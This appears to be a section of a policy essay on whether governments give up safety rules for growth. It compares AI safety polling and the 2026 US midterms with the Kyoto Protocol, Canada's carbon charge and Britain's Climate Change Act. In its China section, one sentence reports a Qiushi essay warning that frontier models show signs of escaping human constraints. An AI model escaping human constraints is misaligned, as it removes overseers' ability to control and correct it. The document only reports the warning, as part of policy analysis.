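- Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025, according to Uchida's *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (2025). As Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% said the government should maintain "rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI capabilities develop more slowly. Another 9% wanted development "as quickly as possible, even if it means reducing rules", and 11% were unsure.
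- Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) covers 2,000 adults. Of these, 54% chose "more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress", 23% chose "faster AI progress, even if it means less government oversight", and 23% were unsure.
- Fox News interviewed 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026 and asked what regulation should put first. According to Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation.

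Demand Progress is an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, yet its question produced the smallest majority, probably because of the wording. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules for both AI safety and data security, and almost everyone wants data security. Demand Progress asked about *more government*, which many Americans distrust whatever the subject. Both polls found a majority for caution, but its size depends a good deal on the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults in favour of an immediate pause in developing it until someone proves it safe, a step few legislators have come close to backing.

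The most recent large poll, reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But most adults also rated growing the economy as highly important, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The poll didn't ask people to choose between the two goals, so the results don't show which they would give up.

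In British polls, 89% favour an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation. Neither figure shows whether people would give up any growth for more regulation. Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, said she wanted Britain to "achieve the fastest rate of AI adoption" in the G7. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* describes that goal as out of touch with many voters.

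### Why the polls can't settle the matter

Survey respondents give up nothing by choosing caution. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and somebody who favours "rules for AI safety" may never have heard of pre-release testing. It also did not specify what people would sacrifice if AI developed "more slowly", which might mean waiting six months for a better chatbot or receiving a smaller pension.

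Many respondents probably don't think caution means giving up economic gains, because they don't expect AI to make them richer. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 19% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy. YouGov (2026) found that more people expect AI to harm the economy than to benefit it. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to increase them. When people who believe this ask for slower development, they think they are protecting both prosperity and safety.

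This makes the polls weaker evidence that voters would accept lower growth for safety. It also weakens Sacks's argument, since a government can hardly count on gratitude for growth that people expect to put them out of work. People have become more pessimistic about AI while the boom has continued. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, found that optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs had fallen since the year before. Among adults under 30, who use AI a lot, 47% now think it does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026).

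An opinion must also be strong enough to change a vote. In AP-NORC's poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, so even voters who cared deeply about AI might not have known whom to support. Concern about safety may also be widespread but weak. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of how willing they then were to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Politicians who weaken a rule against catastrophic accidents may therefore risk fewer votes than the 80% in Gallup's survey would suggest, while those who approve an unpopular data centre may risk more.

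### A boom with little hiring

The public's pessimism about jobs has some basis. American employers added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, as Bove reports, and health care alone added about 375,000. The rest of the economy therefore lost roughly 219,000. Manufacturing, which the Trump administration had promised to revive, lost nearly 110,000. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs researchers called this a period of "jobless growth".

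The figures show that a country can have an AI boom without much growth in employment, but AI may not have caused the weak hiring. Tariffs raised companies' costs in the same year, and fewer immigrants arrived to take jobs. Unemployment was only 4.2% shortly before the November 2026 elections, which suggests that the number of people looking for work was also growing slowly.

According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Almost all of the gap came from employers not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

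The report names AI only as a possible cause, and that caution is warranted. The size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would otherwise have continued, although many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates had since risen. The decline also began in the spring of 2023, when few firms used AI for much, though AI could have widened the gap later. Missing jobs also differ politically from a factory closure, which angers many people at once on a known date. A graduate who never gets an interview may not know that the labour market has changed.

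Most of the jobs the boom creates are in construction. The American Edge Project, which lobbies for the technology industry, counted nearly 2,800 data centres planned or under way and expected them to bring 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that the benefits to a town fall substantially once construction ends. Temporary jobs may help a politician win the next election, but they do little to fund pensions.

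### The midterm elections of 2026

In November 2026 Trump's Republicans defended both houses of Congress while the economy was growing well, largely because of AI. *Midterms* (2026), a blog post by an economist just before the vote, reports GDP growth of 3.4% in the third quarter, inflation of 3.4%, and record-low consumer sentiment. The growth raised the Republicans' chances in Fair's model, which gave the Democrats only a 60% chance of taking the House. The prediction market Kalshi put the Democrats' chance at 91%.

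The Democrats won both houses by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The likelier result happening doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but the size of the victory fits the gloomier reading of the economy much better. If voters reward AI-led growth, the reward was too small to prevent the party in power from losing.

One election can't prove that voters don't reward growth. The president's party nearly always loses seats at midterms. Petrol was also expensive because of the war with Iran, and tariffs had become unpopular. The Republicans might have done even worse in a recession. GDP may also have become a bad measure of what voters experience, because spending on data centres can raise GDP long before it raises pay. Some forecasters use growth in households' disposable income instead.

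AI became a prominent subject in the campaign. According to WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Most of the safety rules in dispute address a different concern, the danger of a catastrophic accident with a frontier model. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

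The AI industry's campaign spending achieved little. A campaign group aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million to spend, and Anthropic had given $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Transformer concluded that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. This is encouraging for supporters of safety rules, but a group's record depends partly on which candidates it chooses, and in a Democratic landslide almost any group that backed Democrats would have a good record. Anthropic's donation also means that the contest was partly between AI companies.

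Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. At the least, the result makes it harder for members of Congress to argue that voters will punish anyone who regulates AI. Those who still oppose regulation may believe it would hurt the economy, or they may be worried about donors or China.

### China's reliance on growth

A government's dependence on growth evidently doesn't stop it from promising stricter AI rules. China's rulers also depend on growth for acceptance, and because the country holds no competitive national elections, unhappy citizens cannot vote for a different government. This might make the regime especially reluctant to risk growth for safety. But on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle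 of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In the same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Claassen and Magalhães cite research that may help explain this: the Chinese government bases its claim to rule on social stability and national power as well as on growth, and an AI disaster would threaten all three. The planning agency has announced an intention and not yet a law, and the eventual rules may protect the Party's control more than the public's safety.

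## The United States and the Kyoto Protocol

The United States has declined a rule against a global danger before, citing its economy as one reason. In December 1997, negotiators from more than 160 countries met in Kyoto, Japan, and agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The American limit was an average of 7% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, took on no limits.

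The American target of 7% below 1990 emissions required a cut of more than 7%, because emissions were rising. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), an independent statistical agency within the Department of Energy, forecast in *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* (1998) that American energy use would release 1,791 million tonnes of carbon in 2010, a third more than in 1990. Meeting the target meant releasing about 1,250 million, or 30% less than the forecast. Countries could cut their own emissions by less if they planted forests, which absorb carbon, or bought permits from countries that had emitted less than their limit. Most of the later argument about cost depended on how much of this the rules would allow, which negotiators had not yet settled.

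### The Senate's two conditions

The U.S. Senate, which must approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority, had stated its terms five months before Kyoto. On 25 July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a climate treaty that limits the emissions of industrialised countries unless it also sets limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period", or any climate treaty that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". The senators also wanted any treaty to come with a detailed analysis of its costs.

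The resolution had no legal force and did not define "serious harm". The senators voted without an official estimate. In an article in that day's Congressional Record (1997), the Republican politician Jack Kemp complained that the Clinton administration had been promising its economic model for more than a year. According to the preamble, the senators thought unequal treatment, together with the size of the cuts, could hurt American jobs and trade. The two conditions therefore overlap, since part of the feared harm came from the exemption.

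The Protocol did not meet the condition on developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998, but Clinton had said he would not submit it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" from key developing countries. Stuart Eizenstat, an under secretary of state, assured senators that the government would not impose binding limits on business without Senate approval, according to the Washington Examiner's *Et Tu, Kyoto* (1998). The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*, a 1999 report for members of Congress, attributes the lack of a serious attempt at ratification to worries about cost, competitiveness and the exemption for developing countries, and to doubts about the science.

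### Bush's letter

President George W. Bush turned this postponement into a refusal. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), dated 13 March, he opposed the Protocol because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". He cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus that the Protocol was unfair and ineffective, although the senators had voted before the Protocol existed. But in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* (2001), Byrd told the Senate that he had urged the administration not to abandon the talks and was disappointed that it had stayed on the sidelines.

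Much of the letter concerns a different rule, a limit on carbon dioxide from American power plants. Bush had promised to reduce these emissions during his campaign, according to the Office of Senator Kerry's *Kerry Decries Bush Administration Abandonment of Critical Climate Change Treaty* (2001). In the letter, he rejected a mandatory limit, citing rising energy prices, electricity shortages in California and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He also cited "important new information" from a government report on costs, which found that limits on carbon dioxide would push power companies from coal to gas and make electricity much more expensive. The letter cites no finding that climate change was less dangerous than scientists had thought.

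### Two estimates of the same treaty

By then, Washington had been arguing for three years about what the protocol would cost. Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers published its estimate in July 1998 in a White House report, *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change*. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) published its own that October at the request of the House Committee on Science. It analyzed six cases that differed in how far the United States had to reduce its own energy-related emissions.

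| For 2010 | Council of Economic Advisers | EIA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the required cut made in the United States | 12–18% | about 20% to 100% |
| Price of a permit to emit one tonne of carbon | $14–23 | $67–348 |
| Rise in the price of a gallon of petrol | 4–6 cents | 14–66 cents |
| Annual cost as a share of GDP | about 0.1% | 1.0–4.2%, or 0.6–1.9% with a cut in payroll taxes |

These prices are per tonne of carbon. Most carbon taxes are set per tonne of carbon dioxide, and in that unit the council's range is about $4–6 and the EIA's is about $18–95.

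The top row explains most of the difference in permit prices. Suppose an American power company would have to spend $190 to cut its emissions by one tonne, while a Russian steelworks could do it for $20. If the American company pays the Russian one a little over $20 to make the cut, emissions fall by the same amount for about a tenth of the money. Russia and its neighbours also had permits to sell without making any effort, because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Critics called these permits "hot air".

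The council calculated that trading among industrialised countries would lower the permit price by 72%, and that including key developing countries would lower it by 88%. Its $23 estimate included those countries, which implies a price of about $190 without trading and $54 with trading among industrialised countries only. The $23 estimate therefore depended on key developing countries accepting limits, even if only at the level their emissions would have reached anyway. The Senate had demanded something close to this, but Clinton had not obtained it.

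It also assumed that other countries would let Americans buy almost all of their cuts abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Protocol allowed trading only as a supplement to cuts at home, and the European Union wanted to cap it at half. The service considered savings of 80% to 90% unrealistic.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, later compared the estimates on equal terms. The IPCC's *International Emissions Quota Trading Regimes* gives these permit prices, in 1990 dollars per tonne of carbon:

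| | No trading | Trading among industrialised countries | Worldwide trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 154 | 43 | 18 |
| EIA | 251 | 110 | 57 |

The highest estimated price is 14 times the lowest. Removing trading from the council's estimate multiplies the price by 8.6, and then switching to the EIA's model multiplies it by another 1.6. If we switch models first, the switch multiplies the price by 3.2 and removing trading multiplies it by another 4.4. Trading has the larger effect in either order. The comparison is rough because the EIA could not model an international permit market and its trading prices come from cases with smaller domestic emissions cuts.

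The models differed in how quickly people could adapt. According to the EIA's chapter *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol*, consumers in the model the administration relied on began adjusting in 2001 and responded to higher prices as fully by 2010 as they might over a much longer period. In the EIA's own analysis, consumers began adjusting in 2005, the start date the House committee had requested.

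Trading does not explain the 4.2% of GDP. The council estimated that its widest form of trading would cut the total cost by 80% or more, so its $12 billion a year implies about $60 billion without trading, or a little over 0.5% of GDP. The nearest equivalent in the EIA's strictest case is the loss of productive capacity with labour and capital fully employed, which is 0.8% of GDP. Most of the rest of the 4.2% comes from temporary disruption, as expensive energy leaves workers and machines idle. The council left this out of its model by assuming that total employment would not change.

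The government could also have reduced the disruption through its choice of tax cuts. In the strictest case the Energy Information Administration modeled, GDP would have fallen by 4.2% if the government returned the money from selling permits through lower income taxes, but by only 1.9% if it cut payroll taxes, which would also have reduced employers' costs. Annual growth between 2005 and 2010 would have slowed from 2.0% to 1.2% with the income tax cut, or to 1.6% with the payroll tax cut. The agency expected GDP in 2020 to be only 0.2% to 0.8% lower than without the treaty.

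### How each side used the numbers

In *The Economic Impact of Kyoto*, Janet Yellen (1998), chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, told a House committee in March that net costs were "likely to be small" if the cuts were efficient and negotiations succeeded. *The Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change*, an Energy Department appendix, puts the cost at about 0.1% of GDP and criticises most of the high estimates for ignoring emissions trading, but it does not mention alongside that figure that the trading partners included countries with no obligation to take part.

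Opponents of the treaty preferred the EIA's strictest case. The Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report On the Impact of Kyoto* calls the agency's study a "knockout punch" and warns of petrol costing 66 cents a gallon more. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, warned in *The Kyoto Protocol* of 1.1 to 4.9 million lost jobs, though it stated that these figures assumed no international trading. Supporters attacked the EIA. The Alliance to Save Energy's *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) faults it for neglecting energy efficiency.

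Yet the EIA's own summary put the protocol's cost at 0.1% to 4.2% of GDP, so either side could have quoted it. The low figure is the lasting loss in the mildest case, while the high figure includes temporary disruption in the strictest case, so the range is wider than the uncertainty about any one outcome. People who quote the disputed estimates of AI's share of growth can likewise choose between definitions.

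The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Clinton-Gore and the Costs of Kyoto* suggests that the administration had pulled its numbers "out of thin air", since respected private forecasters expected costs ten to twenty times higher. One of them, Charles River Associates, had found that worldwide trading would cut the price by 83%. The forecasters broadly agreed about how much trading could save but disagreed about whether it would happen, which depended on diplomacy and could not be determined with an economic model.

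### China, India and the energy firms

Competition with developing countries is a strong rival explanation. Their exemption comes first in both the Senate's conditions and Bush's letter. But the senators also had an objection to the exemption that was unrelated to American growth. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015, so a treaty that exempted developing countries could not solve the problem for long.

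If rivalry with China was the real obstacle, the United States should have been willing to accept a treaty that also bound China. This was never tested, because China had not agreed to a limit. Bush's refusal to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants is a partial test, since they do not compete with Chinese ones. More expensive electricity would have raised costs for factories that do compete, but in his letter he cited consumers and energy shortages instead. This suggests that the obstacle was the domestic economy or the companies that sell coal.

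Those companies had far more to lose than the country did. In three of its scenarios, the Energy Information Administration expected coal production in 2010 to be 20%, 52% and 71% lower than without the treaty. Its briefing paper, Energy Information Administration (1998), estimates that between 10,000 and 43,000 coal-mining jobs were at risk, out of only about 69,000 that would have remained by then without the treaty. Industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, helped fund two of the private studies that predicted high costs.

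*US says, in effect, "screw our promises, screw the planet"*, a post on the blog All Our Yesterdays, describes the Senate vote as the culmination of a well-funded corporate campaign. The campaign was real, but it probably doesn't explain all 95 votes, since the resolution's sponsors included both senators from Hawaii, which has no coal mines. Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for Bush's reversal on power plants, which came less than two months after he took office and, according to Kerry, undermined his own environment and Treasury chiefs. But California was short of electricity at the time, and concern about energy prices might have led Bush to do the same without any lobbying.

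### Answers to the four questions

Nearly the whole American economy depended on burning fuel, which produced 83% of the country's greenhouse gases in 1990. Coal generated more than half of its electricity. The Protocol would have limited fuel burning rather than ended it, so the growth at stake was much smaller. Even in the Energy Information Administration's strictest case, the lasting loss would have been under 1% of GDP, though the temporary loss might have been several times larger.

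The Senate and Bush both gave growth as their reason for opposing the Protocol, before or as they acted. Bush's letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was writing to four senators, including Hagel, who wanted to hear an economic objection. But *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001) reports that he repeated the objection in public on 28 March, rejecting the Protocol because it would "harm our economy and hurt our workers". Clinton's officials insisted that the cost would be small and gave the exemption for developing countries as their reason for waiting.

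The United States declined to accept any binding national limit on emissions, and Bush also rejected a mandatory limit on emissions from power plants. That left a 1992 convention, which encouraged rich countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. By 1996, American emissions were already 8% above their 1990 level.

*Do other explanations fit as well?* Other explanations fit Clinton's inaction better. His own economists put the cost of the treaty at only 0.1% of GDP, and he still did not submit it to the Senate. The exemption for developing countries and the lack of Senate votes are enough to explain why. Bush's refusal comes closer to subordinating climate protection to growth. He cited new information about costs but none that reduced the danger, and he did not compare the two. Yet the White House analysis of 1998 had quoted an estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost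 the American economy 1.1% of GDP a year. The exemption gave Bush an independent reason to reject the Protocol, but it does not explain his decision not to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. Either concern for growth or pressure from the coal industry would have led to that decision.

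## Canada's carbon charge on consumers

Canadians paid for a climate rule through a carbon charge at the petrol pump and on their heating bills, from April 2019 until their government abolished the charge six years later. Americans, by contrast, never paid for the Kyoto Protocol's limits because the United States never joined it.

The federal fuel charge applied in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. It began at $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide a fuel would release (all dollars here are Canadian), and the Government of Canada's *Fuel Charge Rates in Listed Provinces and Territories* (2018) listed annual rises of $10, to $50 in 2022. In December 2020 Justin Trudeau's government added rises of $15 a year, to $170 in 2030. Trudeau was already using growth as an argument for the charge, saying "The cleaner your economy, the faster and stronger it will grow," as Hart Energy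 reported.

Drivers paid 4.4 cents a litre on petrol in 2019 and 17.6 cents from April 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Fuel charge rates*. At $170 a tonne, they would have paid about 37 cents.

The government returned the money within the province where it was collected. Households got 93% of it, small and medium-sized businesses 5% and Indigenous governments 2%. A household's rebate depended on its province, its size and whether it was in a rural area, but not on how much fuel it burned.

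### One family's costs and rebate

In the year from April 2024, the charge was $80 a tonne. A family of four in an Ontario city that burned 2,000 litres of petrol and heated its house with 2,200 cubic metres of natural gas that year would have paid $352 on the petrol and $336 on the gas, or $688 in all. Its rebate would have been $1,120, leaving $432 to cover sales tax on the charge and whatever businesses added to their prices because of it.

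If the family drives less and uses 500 fewer litres of fuel, it pays $88 less in carbon charges and still receives $1,120. The rebate therefore didn't cancel the incentive to burn less fuel, although critics often supposed it did.

The Government of Canada's *Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024) gives official averages that include the indirect costs:

| Household, 2024–25 | Cost | Rebate | Net gain |
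|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, average | $869 | $1,124 | $255 |
| Ontario, poorest fifth | $388 | $723 | $335 |
| Alberta, average | $1,056 | $1,779 | $723 |
| Alberta, poorest fifth | $419 | $1,154 | $735 |

The average household could get back more than it paid because businesses also paid the charge, including on goods they sold abroad, and most of that money went to households. The 2024–25 rebates in both provinces also included adjustments for earlier years.

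### Heating oil and "axe the tax"

On 26 October 2023 Trudeau announced that the government would stop applying the carbon charge to heating oil. The exemption was to run from that November until March 2027, and it saved a household burning 2,000 litres a year about $350. On the same day, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Doubling the rural top-up rate for fuel charge rebates* (2024), the government raised the rural supplement to the rebate from 10% to 20%.

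Oil heating is most common in the Atlantic provinces, where the charge had taken effect only that July and Liberal members of parliament feared for their seats. Most Prairie households heat with natural gas, which releases less carbon than oil for the same heat, and they kept paying the charge. A minister, Gudie Hutchings, suggested on television that the Prairies might get a similar hearing if they elected more Liberals. Saskatchewan's government responded by refusing to collect the charge on gas heating from January 2024.

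The government exempted heating oil from the carbon charge in response to household bills. Nobody could have expected cheaper heating oil in a few small provinces to change Canada's growth rate. The exemption also undermined the government's case for the charge. Ministers kept saying that the rebate left most families better off, and if that was true, it was hard to see why families who heated with oil needed help.

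Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, made "axe the tax" his slogan. The charge was an easy target because it rose every April and drivers noticed petrol prices every week. The rebate arrived four times a year, usually by bank transfer, and in February 2024 the government was still urging banks to label the deposits consistently. Inflation had also passed 8% in 2022, and people angry about prices could blame the tax, although the Bank of Canada estimated that each year's increase in the charge added only about 0.15 percentage points to inflation.

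### The Budget Officer's two answers

Both sides took their numbers from the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who gives parliament independent financial analysis. The office used two methods to estimate whether families gained or lost. The "fiscal" estimate compares what a household pays in the charge and sales tax with its rebate. The broader estimate also counts the wages and investment income the household loses because the charge makes the economy slightly smaller.

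The broader estimates that the office published in 2022 and 2023 mistakenly counted the cost of the separate carbon price on industry as part of the cost of the fuel charge. Analysts estimate the fuel charge's effect by comparing a model of the economy that has the charge with one that doesn't, and they had accidentally removed the industrial carbon price from the second model as well. Staff found the error in April 2024.

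*A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (Ammar and Laurin, 2024) provided the correction that October, using the environment department's model instead of the office's own. Its estimate of lost income was about 40% smaller than the 2022 estimate, though the two aren't strictly comparable. The average household still had a net loss when lost income was included. For Ontario in 2024–25, the paper estimated that the average household would gain $173 on the fiscal measure but lose $399 on the broader measure, which includes lost income.

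Few families lose close to the $399 average. On the broader measure, the poorest fifth of Ontario households gained $322 and the second-poorest $88, while the middle fifth lost $241, the second-richest $432 and the richest $1,729. Without the richest fifth, who own most of the investments, the average loss is about $66.

Yves Giroux, the Budget Officer, told Global News that the overall story had not changed. The environment minister and Poilievre each claimed victory (CTV News, *Poilievre, Guilbeault claim victory after federal budget watchdog’s updated carbon tax report*), and each could cite a real number. Neither number included the benefit of a cooler climate or the cost of cutting the same emissions another way, so neither could show whether the charge was worth keeping.

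### Carney's first act

Mark Carney, a former central banker, promised to end the consumer charge while running to succeed Trudeau as Liberal leader. He had called it "too divisive", according to CTV News' *Government moves to purge consumer carbon pricing from law*. On 14 March 2025, the day he became prime minister, his cabinet ordered its removal, and the rates fell to zero on 1 April. In *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025), the Government of Canada promised a last rebate from 22 April, worth up to $456 to a family of four before any rural supplement. The payments were due to start three weeks after the charge ended and six days before a general election, which the Liberals won.

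Carney kept the carbon price on industry, which the government said it intended to strengthen. British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax at the same time. Poilievre still kept his slogan for the campaign (Ritchie, 2025, *Prime Minister Mark Carney’s cabinet terminates consumer carbon price*).

### The price on industry since then

A large plant pays the industrial price only on emissions above a standard set for its level of output. If a cement works emits 100,000 tonnes and its standard is 90,000, it owes $950,000 at $95 a tonne. That averages $9.50 for each tonne emitted, but every extra tonne it cuts saves the full $95. The plant can also cover its excess with credits bought from cleaner plants. If credits cost $35, it would pay $350,000, and cutting another tonne would save only $35.

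This had happened in Alberta, which produces most of Canada's oil. Credits there generally traded at $30 to $40 in early 2026, according to Torys' *A carbon and crude compromise* (2026), because there were too many of them.

In May 2026 Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, agreed on a new carbon price schedule. EY (2026) lists an official ("headline") price of $95 in 2026, $115 in 2030, $130 in 2035 and $140 in 2040. The old plan set a price of $170 for 2030. Alberta also promised a minimum price for credits from 2030 and a market price of $130 by 2040. The federal standard for industrial prices in other provinces is to follow the same schedule, according to Osler's *Future of Canada’s carbon markets anchored by Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement*.

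The two governments will also sign contracts that guarantee companies a carbon price when they invest in cutting emissions. According to Blakes' *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU*, a government that repeals its carbon pricing takes on full liability for the contracts. This is a clever protection, because a future premier who wants to scrap the price would first have to find the money to cover that liability.

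Even so, the Canadian Climate Institute, a research organisation, found that the wider deal would do little to reduce emissions, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026). The weaker price may also hurt trade. The European Union charges importers for the carbon in certain goods. Ottawa is seeking an exemption, according to Beer's *Carbon Border Tax Tiff Could Undercut Canada-EU Alliance* (2026).

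Governments retreated further that autumn. In October federal and provincial officials began discussing how to link their carbon markets, but in November Ontario moved to cut emissions charges after large electricity users warned that their rates would rise steeply. *Ontario’s $800-million retreat on industrial carbon pricing* (Findlay, 2026) connects the decision to the cost of building enough power supply for new industry, including data centres. On 3 December Carney admitted that Canada would miss its 2030 target of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 2005 level. He expected a cut of about a quarter and ruled out "raising costs for families" during global price shocks (Cruise, 2026, *Carney Admits Canada Won't Hit Its 2030 Climate Target*). *Carney concedes Canada will miss climate targets, shifts to investment-led plan* (ABC News, 2026) describes a strategy that favours investment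 over regulation and aims to make Canada an energy superpower.

### Household bills or growth?

When Carney ended the consumer charge, he talked mainly about household budgets. Global News reported that he wanted "more money in the pockets of Canadians". He also mentioned building the economy, and CBC's *Carney kills consumer carbon tax in first move as prime minister* reports that he said companies should be competitive, but he tied this to a larger set of measures. The official announcement did not claim that ending the charge would raise GDP, although the government had an estimate it could have used.

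Carney's decision to drop the consumer fuel charge and keep the industrial carbon price is consistent with concern about growth. The environment department estimated that all carbon pricing together would cut emissions by 62 million tonnes in 2030 and lower GDP by 0.9%. A fuel charge in every province would account for 15 million of those tonnes and 0.7% of GDP, which leaves 47 million tonnes for the industrial price, at a cost of about 0.2% of GDP. The subtraction is rough, because the figures are rounded and the two policies interact. Still, a government that wanted the largest cut in emissions for the least lost output would also have dropped the fuel charge and kept the industrial price.

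The timing is a better way to tell the explanations apart. The GDP estimate was months old, and Trudeau had kept the charge despite it. By March 2025, however, the Liberals had a new leader and an election to fight. Household costs are enough to explain the decision, even if concern about growth played no part.

The distinction matters for AI because few safety rules impose a visible cost on voters. If a government requires a handful of developers to test their models, nobody sees the cost on a petrol receipt, and an opposition leader would struggle to campaign against it. The greater danger is that such a rule is weakened in negotiation, as Canada's industrial carbon price was. Energy companies had long wanted that price scrapped, according to Narcity's *Feds, Alberta near deal on industrial carbon price*. It survived the revolt against the consumer charge, but its planned 2030 level was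 then cut by a third in a negotiation that most drivers had no reason to follow.

A rule on companies can still become a fight about household bills, as happened in Australia. The country's carbon price, introduced in 2012, applied directly to a few hundred large emitters, but electricity companies passed it on to customers. Tony Abbott campaigned against it as a tax on families. His government repealed it in July 2014 and promised that this would save the average household A$550 a year.

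### The four questions in Canada

Little growth depended on removing the consumer charge. The charge would have lowered GDP by about 0.6% by 2030 in the provinces where it applied. In Ontario, the loss was 0.4% in 2024 and would have reached 0.7% by 2030, which is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The treasury did not depend on the revenue either, since it gave back the $13 billion it expected to collect in 2024–25. More growth depends on Alberta's oil. The Prime Minister's Office expects the carbon capture project tied to a new pipeline to add $16.5 billion to GDP, and the pipeline is meant to carry at least a million barrels a day to Asian markets.

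Officials gave growth as a reason for the Alberta agreement far more openly than for ending the consumer charge. In announcing the agreement, they repeatedly cited exports, investment and jobs. They also argued that the old carbon market was failing, and the price of credits supports that claim.

Canada cut the consumer charge to zero, giving up almost 13 million tonnes of emissions reductions expected in 2030, roughly 2% of its current emissions. The effect of weakening the industrial price is harder to measure. The price cut is large compared with the old schedule, but a headline price of $170 has little effect where credits sell for $35, and a firm minimum could make polluting more expensive than it is now. The outcome depends largely on how high Alberta sets that minimum.

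Voters' anger about prices explains the end of the consumer charge, so this was not a case of subordination to growth, even though the assessed danger of climate change had not fallen. The Alberta agreement is a better candidate, because growth was a stated aim and the government accepted a slower schedule without claiming that the danger had fallen. But lobbying by energy companies and Ottawa's wish to end a long quarrel with Alberta would both have pushed Carney towards much the same deal.

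## Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain put a binding limit on its emissions into law during a financial crisis. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in November 2008, two months after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed and a few weeks after the British government rescued several of the country's largest banks. All the main parties supported the law, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. In October, as the crisis deepened, the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, raised the bill's 2050 target from a 60% cut in emissions to an 80% cut. The law's passage suggests that governments that need growth do not always avoid rules against distant dangers.

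The Climate Change Act was easier to pass than its date suggests. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had spent years building support, and 130,000 people had asked their MPs for a climate law. An official review by the economist Nicholas Stern had concluded in 2006 that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of GDP a year and that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5%. The coal industry, which fought the Kyoto Protocol in America, employed only a few thousand people in Britain by then. Most of the cost would fall on later governments.

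### From a 2050 target to a five-year budget

The *Climate Change Act 2008* required a minister to ensure that the "net UK carbon account" in 2050 is at least 80% below its 1990 level. The net account is the country's emissions minus what forests and other sinks absorb, adjusted for trade in carbon credits. In 2019 Parliament replaced the 80% target with net zero (ClientEarth, *What is the Climate Change Act?*).

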